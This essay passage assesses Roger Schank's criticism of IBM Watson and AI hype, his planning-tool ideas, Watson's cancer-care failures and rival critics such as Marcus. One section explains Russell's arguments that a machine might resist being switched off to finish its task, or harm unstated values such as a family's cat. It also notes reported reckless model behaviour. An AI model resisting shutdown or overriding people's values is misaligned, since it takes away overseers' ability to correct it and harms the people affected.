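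Open-ended advice is harder to grade. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations, each with marking criteria written by doctors. A model earns some of the points by asking for missing information before it gives advice, as a sensible stranger would if asked Schank's question about the drive. OpenAI's o3 earned 60% of the available points, while GPT-4o, from the previous year, earned 32%. Models were getting much better at advising people they did not know, though o3 still missed much of what doctors wanted. Stored memories can also supply some of what Schank said a friend would know, if the user has mentioned it before.

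The questions about Dylan, King and love raise a different problem, because Schank's test can show whether a program asks good questions but not whether it is curious. A language model can easily suggest asking Dylan whether his songs are literature, one of the things Schank wanted to know, but the suggestion doesn't show that the model wants to hear the answer. Schank would not have accepted the model's own claim that it did.

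### The SPGU tool and the "foreseeable future"

Schank had made a more definite forecast six months before the test, in *The SPGU Tool*. He wrote that answering arbitrary questions was well beyond the state of the art, "both now and in the foreseeable future". He thought it was even harder for a computer to understand a person's activity deeply enough to offer advice without being asked.

The forecast about arbitrary questions failed in less than six years. ChatGPT accepted questions on any subject when OpenAI released it in November 2022. It often made things up, but its successors in 2025 and 2026 give useful answers to most questions. Few people foresaw this in 2017, though Schank had come closer in 2015, when he told Singularity Weblog that an intelligent teacher able to hold a conversation was possible within 10 or 20 years "if the money is there". AI did receive the money, but most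 of it went to the statistical methods he dismissed.

His view of unrequested advice has held up better. A coding assistant can read a programmer's files and point out a problem that nobody mentioned, but usually only after someone has given it a task. It also has little information about what its user is doing elsewhere.

Schank's own solution was to restrict the task. His planning assistant, the SPGU tool, would work only if the user did all of the planning inside it. In one of his examples, a manager at a consulting firm plans a data project. When the manager lists the datasets, the program would expect information about who owns each one, what format it is in and how long it will take to arrive. These expectations would help it interpret a question about delays. If the manager forgot about delays, the program could bring them up, and it could later use the same information to estimate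 how long cleaning the data would take.

Schank thought users would stop trusting the tool if its unrequested advice was wrong. When it was unsure, it was to offer a few possible pieces of advice or ask questions first. If that failed, it would pass the problem to a human expert and store the answer for next time. The tool would therefore learn from some of its failures, but Schank did not describe it as changing with every interaction. He had applied the term AI to a similar story-finding program in his 2015 Edge.org essay, even though only people could index its stories, which was a looser standard than he used for other people's programs.

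He also had a commercial interest in the idea. McGill University's *Roger Schank* lists three companies he founded to sell educational software: Cognitive Arts, Socratic Arts and XTOL. In Education Outrage (2013), he announced a Socratic Arts demonstration with 1,000 short videos of doctors talking about what they knew. EXTRA (Experts Telling Relevant Advice), an advice system for DARPA, was meant to find the right story just as someone was about to make a decision. Eponymous Pickle's *Schank's XTOL Experiential Learning* (2015) quotes him as saying his goal was no longer "to build intelligent machines". He now wanted a well-organised store of knowledge that would get smarter over time.

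One of his stories shows how such a store might help where a general rule about fires would lead to the wrong decision. According to Lifeboat Foundation, a ship's boiler caught fire in the Suez Canal, and the captain's superior on board ordered him to keep going because corrupt officials might seize the ship and its cargo if they stopped. Schank found the story strange until he described the situation to another captain, who also said "full speed ahead".

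Schank ended the SPGU post by saying that his team was building the tool and telling readers to watch for it. It is unclear whether his company, Socratic Arts, ever delivered it. The company's *Our Story* mentions proprietary tools and continuing work on just-in-time learning, but not SPGU. This omission is only weak evidence that the tool was never delivered, because Schank had said in 2013 that clients usually wanted their systems kept private. Socratic Arts has since taken up language models, the technology that overtook his forecast. Its *Thought Leadership* recommends them for designing courses and describes a tutor made with ChatGPT.

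### Why Schank was not afraid of AI

In the same 2015 essay, Schank called it "just plain silly" to think that we need to worry about machines, regulate them or give them civil rights. He argued that computers have no human needs, so robot servants would have no reason to form a union or take over the world. He also said a machine that merely counts quickly "has no idea what it is doing". In his post on Jill Watson the following May, he wrote that there was nothing to fear because hardly anyone was working on real AI any more.

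Schank wanted investors to pay for machines with goals, curiosity and the ability to learn from everything, so the last of these reasons, that nobody was building such machines, could only be temporary. If investors had paid for them and the work had succeeded, he would have had to say which goals were safe to give the machines.

Schank's point about understanding is also a poor argument against regulation. Drugs have no needs and don't understand what they do, but governments still require companies to test them. In his own "Happy Dog Story", somebody should have kept checking the dogs even though the drug had no bad intentions.

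Schank's best-known opponent on this subject was Stephen Hawking. In the *Family Feud* post, he complained that Hawking had "yet again" pronounced on AI the week before. Schank was probably referring to a speech of 19 October 2016, which the University of Cambridge printed in *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. Hawking said there was no deep difference between what a brain and a computer could achieve, so computers could in theory match and exceed human intelligence. He added that AI might then develop a will of its own, "a will that is in conflict with ours".

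Schank replied that a machine that can't imagine events and draw conclusions from them would not be very smart, "much less be something to be frightened of". At the end of the post he told Hawking to "listen up" and repeated that a program that does not learn from every interaction is not AI. This was a reasonable answer to fears about Watson, but Hawking was talking about what machines might become, and Schank agreed that computers could in principle be creative. Hawking also warned about autonomous weapons and "new ways for the few to oppress the many". These dangers come from people who use machines, so they don't depend on whether the machines want anything.

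A stronger argument than Hawking's doesn't require a will of the machine's own either. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in the book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a capable machine can be dangerous simply because people gave it the wrong objective. Suppose that people care about n features of the world, but the machine's objective U mentions only k of them:

choose x₁, …, xₙ to maximise U(x₁, …, xₖ), where k < n

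The machine will sacrifice any feature that U leaves out if doing so raises its score even slightly, however much people value that feature. Russell has given the example of a household robot that has to feed hungry children, finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat because nobody specified that the cat was worth more to the family than a meal.

Russell gives a similar explanation of why a machine might resist being switched off. A robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it is "dead". This answers Schank's point about needs directly, because the robot's reason to resist comes from its task and doesn't require a survival instinct or a human fear of death.

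Schank could have replied that nobody would buy a servant that cooked the cat, since he thought a useful servant would have to understand its owner and learn from its mistakes. That reply works for mistakes the owner notices in time and can fix. A better objection to Russell is that language models do not simply maximise a short formula, and have learned from human writing that families love their cats. That makes the crudest failures less likely, but a model that knows what people value may still act against those values while carrying out a task. Anthropic reported reckless behaviour of this general kind by its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

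## Hype, the predicted AI winter and other critics

Schank feared another AI winter rather than AI itself. He ended his post of 19 November 2015, *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI*, with "AI winter is coming soon." He blamed the overselling of expert systems for the winter of the 1980s and for the end of serious language research, and he thought IBM and the press were making the same mistake with Watson. His prediction of another winter could be wrong even if he was right about the 1980s and IBM.

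### What caused the winter of the 1980s

Schank dates the start of the AI winter to 1984, which is too early. He and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, publicly warned of a winter that year, but companies were still investing heavily in expert systems. The market collapsed in 1987, when the makers of Lisp machines, the specialised computers on which many expert systems ran, lost their customers to cheaper general-purpose workstations. In the same year Jacob Schwartz took over computing research at DARPA and cut its AI funding sharply. The *Communications of the ACM* history column "Artificial Intelligence Then and Now" places the winter even later, in the 1990s and early 2000s.

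Overselling was still a major cause. Customers had expected expert systems to replace experts, and found that the rules were expensive to maintain and failed on cases nobody had anticipated. But the cheaper workstations would have ruined the Lisp machine companies even if nobody had exaggerated.

Schank's claim about language research is true mainly of the kind he did himself. From 1987 the US military sponsored the Message Understanding Conferences, where teams competed to extract facts from naval messages and news stories, such as who had attacked whom and with what weapon. FRUMP had done a similar task at Yale. Over the following decade researchers found that statistical methods often did such tasks better than hand-written knowledge, and funding shifted to those methods.

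A lack of money also can't fully explain why hand-written knowledge got no further. In 1984, the year Schank gave for the AI winter, Doug Lenat launched CYC, a project to write down common sense in precise logical form. It lasted decades and took thousands of person-years. The psychologist Gary Marcus shares Schank's view that machines need such knowledge, but Marcus (2020) wrote of CYC in *The Next Decade in AI* that "the payoff has not been compelling". Schank could have replied that CYC used the wrong format. He once asked John McCarthy, another founder of AI, how he could believe that the mind works by a logic invented in the 19th century. But Schank had no example of scripts or stories working on that scale either.

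In his posts of 2015 and 2016, Schank also left his own promises out of the history and blamed expert systems. He used to assure reporters that machines would be as smart as people within his lifetime, and he was still doing so while he ran an AI company. He later blamed exactly this kind of promise for the winter. He had already admitted his own part in his 2008 essay. That year he made a new and equally safe forecast, that humanlike AI would not arrive in his grandson's lifetime.

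### The word "cognitive"

In May 2016 Schank argued in *Is IBM trying to kill off AI research* that hype could also discourage new research. IBM was advertising a "Cognitive Era", with products called Cognitive Health and Cognitive Cooking. To Schank, who had named his own company Cognitive Systems in 1981, "cognitive" referred to human thinking. He said that if IBM claimed to have solved Cognitive Health, people with new ideas about representing medical knowledge might "assume that IBM owns the turf" and give up.

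Schank gave the example of a new drug he was taking. He had a question about it that he could not find answered in any text. An expert at a major hospital told him only that he thought the drug was safe because the expert's own father took it. Schank wanted a computer that could answer such questions, and he pointed out that searching more pages would not help if nobody had written the answer down.

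In the "cognitive" post, researchers stop trying because they wrongly believe that AI works. The 1980s winter had a different mechanism, since investors withdrew their money after AI failed to work. Two weeks earlier, in his post on the Georgia Tech teaching assistant, Schank had described a third problem, in which venture capitalists keep investing but fund the wrong people because they mistake "ELIZA on steroids" for AI.

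STAT, a medical news site, reported in 2017 that hundreds of companies had begun developing medical AI after Watson won *Jeopardy!*, so IBM's claims did not deter competitors. Few of these companies worked on knowledge representation, so Schank was right that his kind of research would get little of the money. But that research lost funding to deep learning, which was producing better results, and IBM's vocabulary probably had very little to do with that.

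Schank blamed the press as much as IBM. In *Stop the AI BS already* (March 2017), he accused eleven outlets of hyping AI in a single week: the Wall Street Journal, Forbes, Fox News, Huffington Post, MIT Technology Review, the Guardian, TechCrunch, Bloomberg, Newsweek, Fortune and Fast Company. He praised only the Atlantic, for an article on how the term AI had become meaningless. He gave no headlines or quotations, so readers could not check whether he was fair.

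At least one of the eleven soon agreed with him. That June, Barb Darrow's Fortune article *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* (2017) admitted that journalists, including Darrow, had fallen into the trap of presenting AI as the greatest or scariest thing ever. An IBM spokeswoman replied that no "serious person" could conclude that Watson was not making progress on important problems.

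### Watson in cancer care

Medicine is the best test of Schank's charge against IBM, because the company made its biggest promises there. In 2015, an IBM executive said that customers could "outthink cancer" with cognitive computing.

IBM had been working with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston since 2012. The project aimed to find the best options for patients, such as clinical trials for people with leukaemia, according to Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. IBM withdrew its support in September 2016. The University of Texas released an audit on 31 January 2017, and The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reported that the hospital had spent $62.1 million on the project and skirted purchasing rules. According to an account quoted in Science-Based Medicine, Watson at first met its goals and impressed the hospital's doctors, but managers had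 snubbed their own computer experts.

Bad management therefore explains part of the failure. But the project's leader, Lynda Chin, told STAT that Watson had trouble with the acronyms, shorthand and mistakes in medical records. Chin said that teaching a machine to read a record was "a lot harder than anyone thought", and Schank had been saying for forty years that reading was hard for machines.

STAT's main investigation appeared in September 2017 and is also available in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. It concerned a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which IBM had been selling for three years. An IBM sales representative had said that it could suggest "even new approaches" to treatment, but all its recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a hospital in New York, who told it how they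 would treat patients with particular characteristics. Watson searched the medical literature only for articles to support the doctors' advice.

So Watson for Oncology resembled the expert systems that Schank blamed for the first disappointment more than the keyword matching he attacked, and it had some of the same problems as those systems. IBM and the doctors needed nearly six years to cover seven types of cancer. When a conference presentation changed the treatment of metastatic lung cancer within a week, the lead trainer called updating the system "a struggle".

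One of Watson's mistakes would have been a good example for Schank's posts. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon, sometimes asked Watson about patients whose breast cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Watson recommended a taxane, a drug Kang normally used only when the cancer had spread there. It cited a study of the drug in patients whose cancer had spread, and could not explain the choice.

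Watson's usefulness depended on where doctors used it. In a Danish hospital it agreed with the local doctors in only about 33% of cases, and the hospital dropped it. Elsewhere agreement reached 96% for some cancers, though this shows only that Watson could repeat what good doctors already did. That was still very useful to a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, where the doctors followed its advice almost every time. IBM told STAT that the product was in its infancy, was improving rapidly and saved doctors time.

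In July 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM slides that mentioned "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Healthcare Dive dates the slides to June and July 2017. IBM and the New York doctors had trained Watson on hypothetical rather than real patients. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, noted that no patients had come to harm. IBM called the report "not an accurate or timely representation". It said that 230 hospitals used its cancer and genomics products and that it had released eleven software updates in the past year.

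The business still failed, and on 21 January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of Watson Health's data and software to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Bloomberg's *IBM Sells Some Watson Health Assets for More Than $1 Billion* (2022) reports that IBM had spent roughly $4 billion on acquisitions for the unprofitable unit. IBM said it "remains committed to Watson".

Schank was right that IBM was overselling Watson, and he said so fourteen months before the Texas audit came out. His word "fraud" is harder to justify, because it implies that IBM knew its claims were false, and in 2015 his only evidence was the advertisements. The best evidence for it came in 2018, when KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* summarised the slides as showing that IBM executives knew about the flawed advice. But what the executives knew in 2017 does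 not prove that IBM intended to deceive people in 2015.

### Why no winter followed

The rest of AI kept growing despite Watson's failure. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put corporate investment in AI at $252 billion in 2024, more than thirteen times the figure for 2014. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent well over $300 billion on capital projects, much of it on data centres for AI. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026).

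AI models also became more capable. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported an increase from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. Schank's forecast was wrong on any reasonable reading of "soon".

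Schank mistakenly treated hype as sufficient for an AI winter. Disappointment spreads only if the technology improves too slowly to keep its backers. Expert systems got slower and harder to maintain as people added rules, whereas neural networks generally got better with more data and computing power. As the Communications of the ACM column describes, big technology companies also used neural networks across their existing products, so many investors were customers too. Some individual products did have winters. Amazon, for instance, lost tens of billions of dollars on its Alexa devices and then cut thousands of jobs.

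AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, November 2026). Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026).

The fall in tech shares is not yet an AI winter, because lower share prices are not in themselves a cut in funding or research. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns and opposition to data centres. Shares can also crash while a technology thrives. Cisco, which made networking equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000, just before the internet bubble burst, but internet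 use kept growing every year. A long fall could still lead to an AI winter if companies could no longer borrow enough to build data centres and had to cut research.

### Gary Marcus

Marcus was the best-known critic of deep learning in the same years, and much of what he wrote sounds like Schank. In *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, an interview for Edge.org, he said that people could find any sentence on the web with the right keywords, but that no system could summarise an article in a way that people could trust. In a passage that the education writer Stephen Downes quotes, he also complained that the field "had lost its way" because its founders had cared about psychology and their successors did not. The founders he named were Minsky, McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, the same four Schank named in the "cognitive" post.

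Marcus was much more specific about what deep learning lacked. He wrote in the New Yorker in 2012 that it had no way of representing causal relationships, such as that between a disease and its symptoms, and would struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling". In a 2013 New Yorker piece, he discussed Hector Levesque's question of whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase, which people can answer without having read about it. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) lists ten problems with deep learning, including its need for huge amounts of data and its difficulty inferring what a text leaves unstated.

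He thought that many of these had a common source, which he had found in an experiment in 1997. He trained small neural networks to give back whatever number they received:

f(x) = x

Marcus trained the networks only on even numbers written in binary, which end in 0. They then handled some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. Given 15 (1111), for example, a network would return 14 (1110), because it had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. A person would have seen that the rule was to copy the number. Marcus concluded that neural networks do well on inputs close to their training examples and fail further away.

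Schank required more of AI than Marcus did. He wanted a program to have goals and to change with every experience, whereas Marcus mostly wanted it to generalise and reason reliably. Marcus did mention children who set themselves new tasks, such as climbing through the back of a chair, and thought that machines able to set their own tasks would be a major advance.

Marcus's examples have aged about as badly as Schank's. In 2018 he suggested that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He knew of nobody who had tried to use it for questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. In 2020 he showed that GPT-2, an early language model, would continue a sentence about a raccoon in a skunk costume with "will be a skunk". The assistants of 2026 get such things right. His complaint that the answers "often cannot be fully trusted" has held up better, since language models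 still sometimes invent facts.

The two men disagreed most about the remedy. Schank wanted people to write scripts and collect experts' stories, while Marcus wanted hybrids that combine neural networks with symbols, the explicit variables and rules of ordinary computer programs. His 2018 Nautilus article, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, was subtitled "We'll need both deep learning and symbol manipulation to build AI." He thought machines would have to learn most of their knowledge, because writing it by hand had gone so badly with CYC. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, scornfully compared work on hybrids to building petrol engines in the age of electric cars.

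Marcus's criticism has held up better than Schank's. Today's assistants write and run programs, and use calculators and proof checkers, all of which manipulate symbols. But the models learned to write those programs largely from text, with much less built-in structure than Marcus expected them to need. He had also made his view hard to refute by writing in *The Next Decade in AI* that if a successful neural network turned out to contain parts that matched symbol manipulation, this would be a victory for symbols, whatever its designers had intended.

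Their methods also differed. Schank usually started from an advertisement and guessed what Watson would do, while Marcus ran experiments, cited other people's and proposed tests that a program could pass or fail. In the New Yorker in 2014, he suggested having a program watch any television show and answer questions about it. His attack on hype in The Gradient, *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, quoted specific examples, including a 2015 Guardian interview in which Hinton enthused about machines mastering conversation. Marcus was also more polite about the technology, which he compared to a power screwdriver that people were using for every job. Like Schank, he had a commercial interest in the alternatives, having founded Geometric Intelligence, a start-up that Uber bought.

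He also warned of a winter, writing in 2018 that the whole field "could be in for a sharp downturn" if driverless cars disappointed people as chatbots had. Driverless cars did arrive much later than their makers had promised, but investment in AI kept growing.

In the 2018 paper, Marcus cites Schank's 1977 book with Abelson but none of his other work, including the blog posts. Marcus recommends their idea of studying how people understand stories and says it is "due for a refresh".

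Schank and Marcus ended up far apart on regulation. Schank thought it silly to regulate machines that did not know what they were doing. Marcus was not very worried in 2018 either, and wrote that apocalyptic fears still seemed like science fiction. But on 16 May 2023 he testified before a US Senate subcommittee, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and an IBM executive, and called for a safety review, like the one for new drugs, before companies released AI systems widely. He also wanted an agency with the power to recall them. He argued for regulation again in his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*. In 2025 he still argued that larger language models alone would not lead to general intelligence.

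Schank and Marcus both believed that the systems did not understand their own output. Schank concluded that there was nothing to fear, while Marcus concluded that relying on them was dangerous. Watson's taxane recommendation shows why Marcus's conclusion follows much better. A program that doesn't understand a patient's condition can do harm if a doctor trusts it.

### Rodney Brooks and Melanie Mitchell

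Rodney Brooks, who cofounded the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum, shared Schank's impatience with frightening stories about AI. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he told readers to "relax" and said that malevolent AI was probably centuries away. He argued that deep learning could label pictures of cats but gave a machine no intentions and little idea of what a cat is. The Roomba couldn't tell a person from any other obstacle, although dogs and even sheep can. Schank was also fond of comparing machines with dogs, and wrote that Watson was not as smart as one.

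Brooks, however, had less faith in written knowledge. He called CYC heroic but said it had not given any system even a simple understanding of the world. He has been more careful with forecasts than Schank. Since 2018 he has published predictions with dates attached and graded them himself every January. In 2023 he said language models are good at producing what an answer should sound like, and in 2025 he argued that humanoid robots would not learn to use their hands well from videos, because videos leave out touch.

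Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, published the essay *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* in the New York Times in November 2018. She had seen earlier predictions of human-level AI fail and was certain that the latest would too. A contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog called the essay "spot-on" about the hype in *Melanie Miller says, "As someone who has worked in A.I. for decades"* (2018), which gets Mitchell's surname wrong.

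Mitchell has since tested AI models, something Schank never did with Watson. In 2025 Mitchell and colleagues gave models puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids. When they presented the grids as text, the best models matched or beat people's accuracy. But when asked to state the rule, the models were more likely than people to describe a superficial pattern that happened to give the right answer. This is a more useful version of Schank's complaint, because the researchers accept that the models succeed and examine how.

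### Who took up the posts

Schank's most enthusiastic reader was probably his friend Gary N. Smith, an economist at Pomona College who wrote *The AI Delusion* (2018). In a 2019 podcast, excerpted in Mind Matters' *Why an AI pioneer thinks Watson is a "fraud"*, Smith repeated the argument about Bob Dylan and quoted the line about fraud. He added that computers got only about 50% right on "it" sentences like Levesque's, no better than guessing, but this evidence soon went out of date.

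Mind Matters was an odd place for Schank's argument to end up. Its publisher defends "human exceptionalism", the view that people are fundamentally different from machines, whereas Schank had spent his career trying to get computers to do what people do.

Schank's former student Kristian Hammond was more hopeful, telling Lohr for the 2023 obituary that language models were the "partner technology" Schank's work had needed. Computer scientists quoted in the obituary thought structured reasoning and facts about the world could make up for the models' lack of common sense.

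Writing scripts and indexing stories took the most labour in Schank's programs, and a language model can do much of that work. Given a recording of the "Happy Dog Story", for example, a model could identify that the speaker's goal was to start human trials quickly, that the plan relied on early animal data, and that nobody kept checking the animals. A planning program could then search for those features and bring up the story when a user was about to make the same mistake. People would still have to check the model's output.

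A language model may not need the rest of Schank's system, which is a problem for Hammond's view. The model can read a plan and the collected stories directly and pick out a relevant story without any script. Scripts would be worth including only if they made the advice more reliable or easier to check, which a company could test by running the program with and without them.
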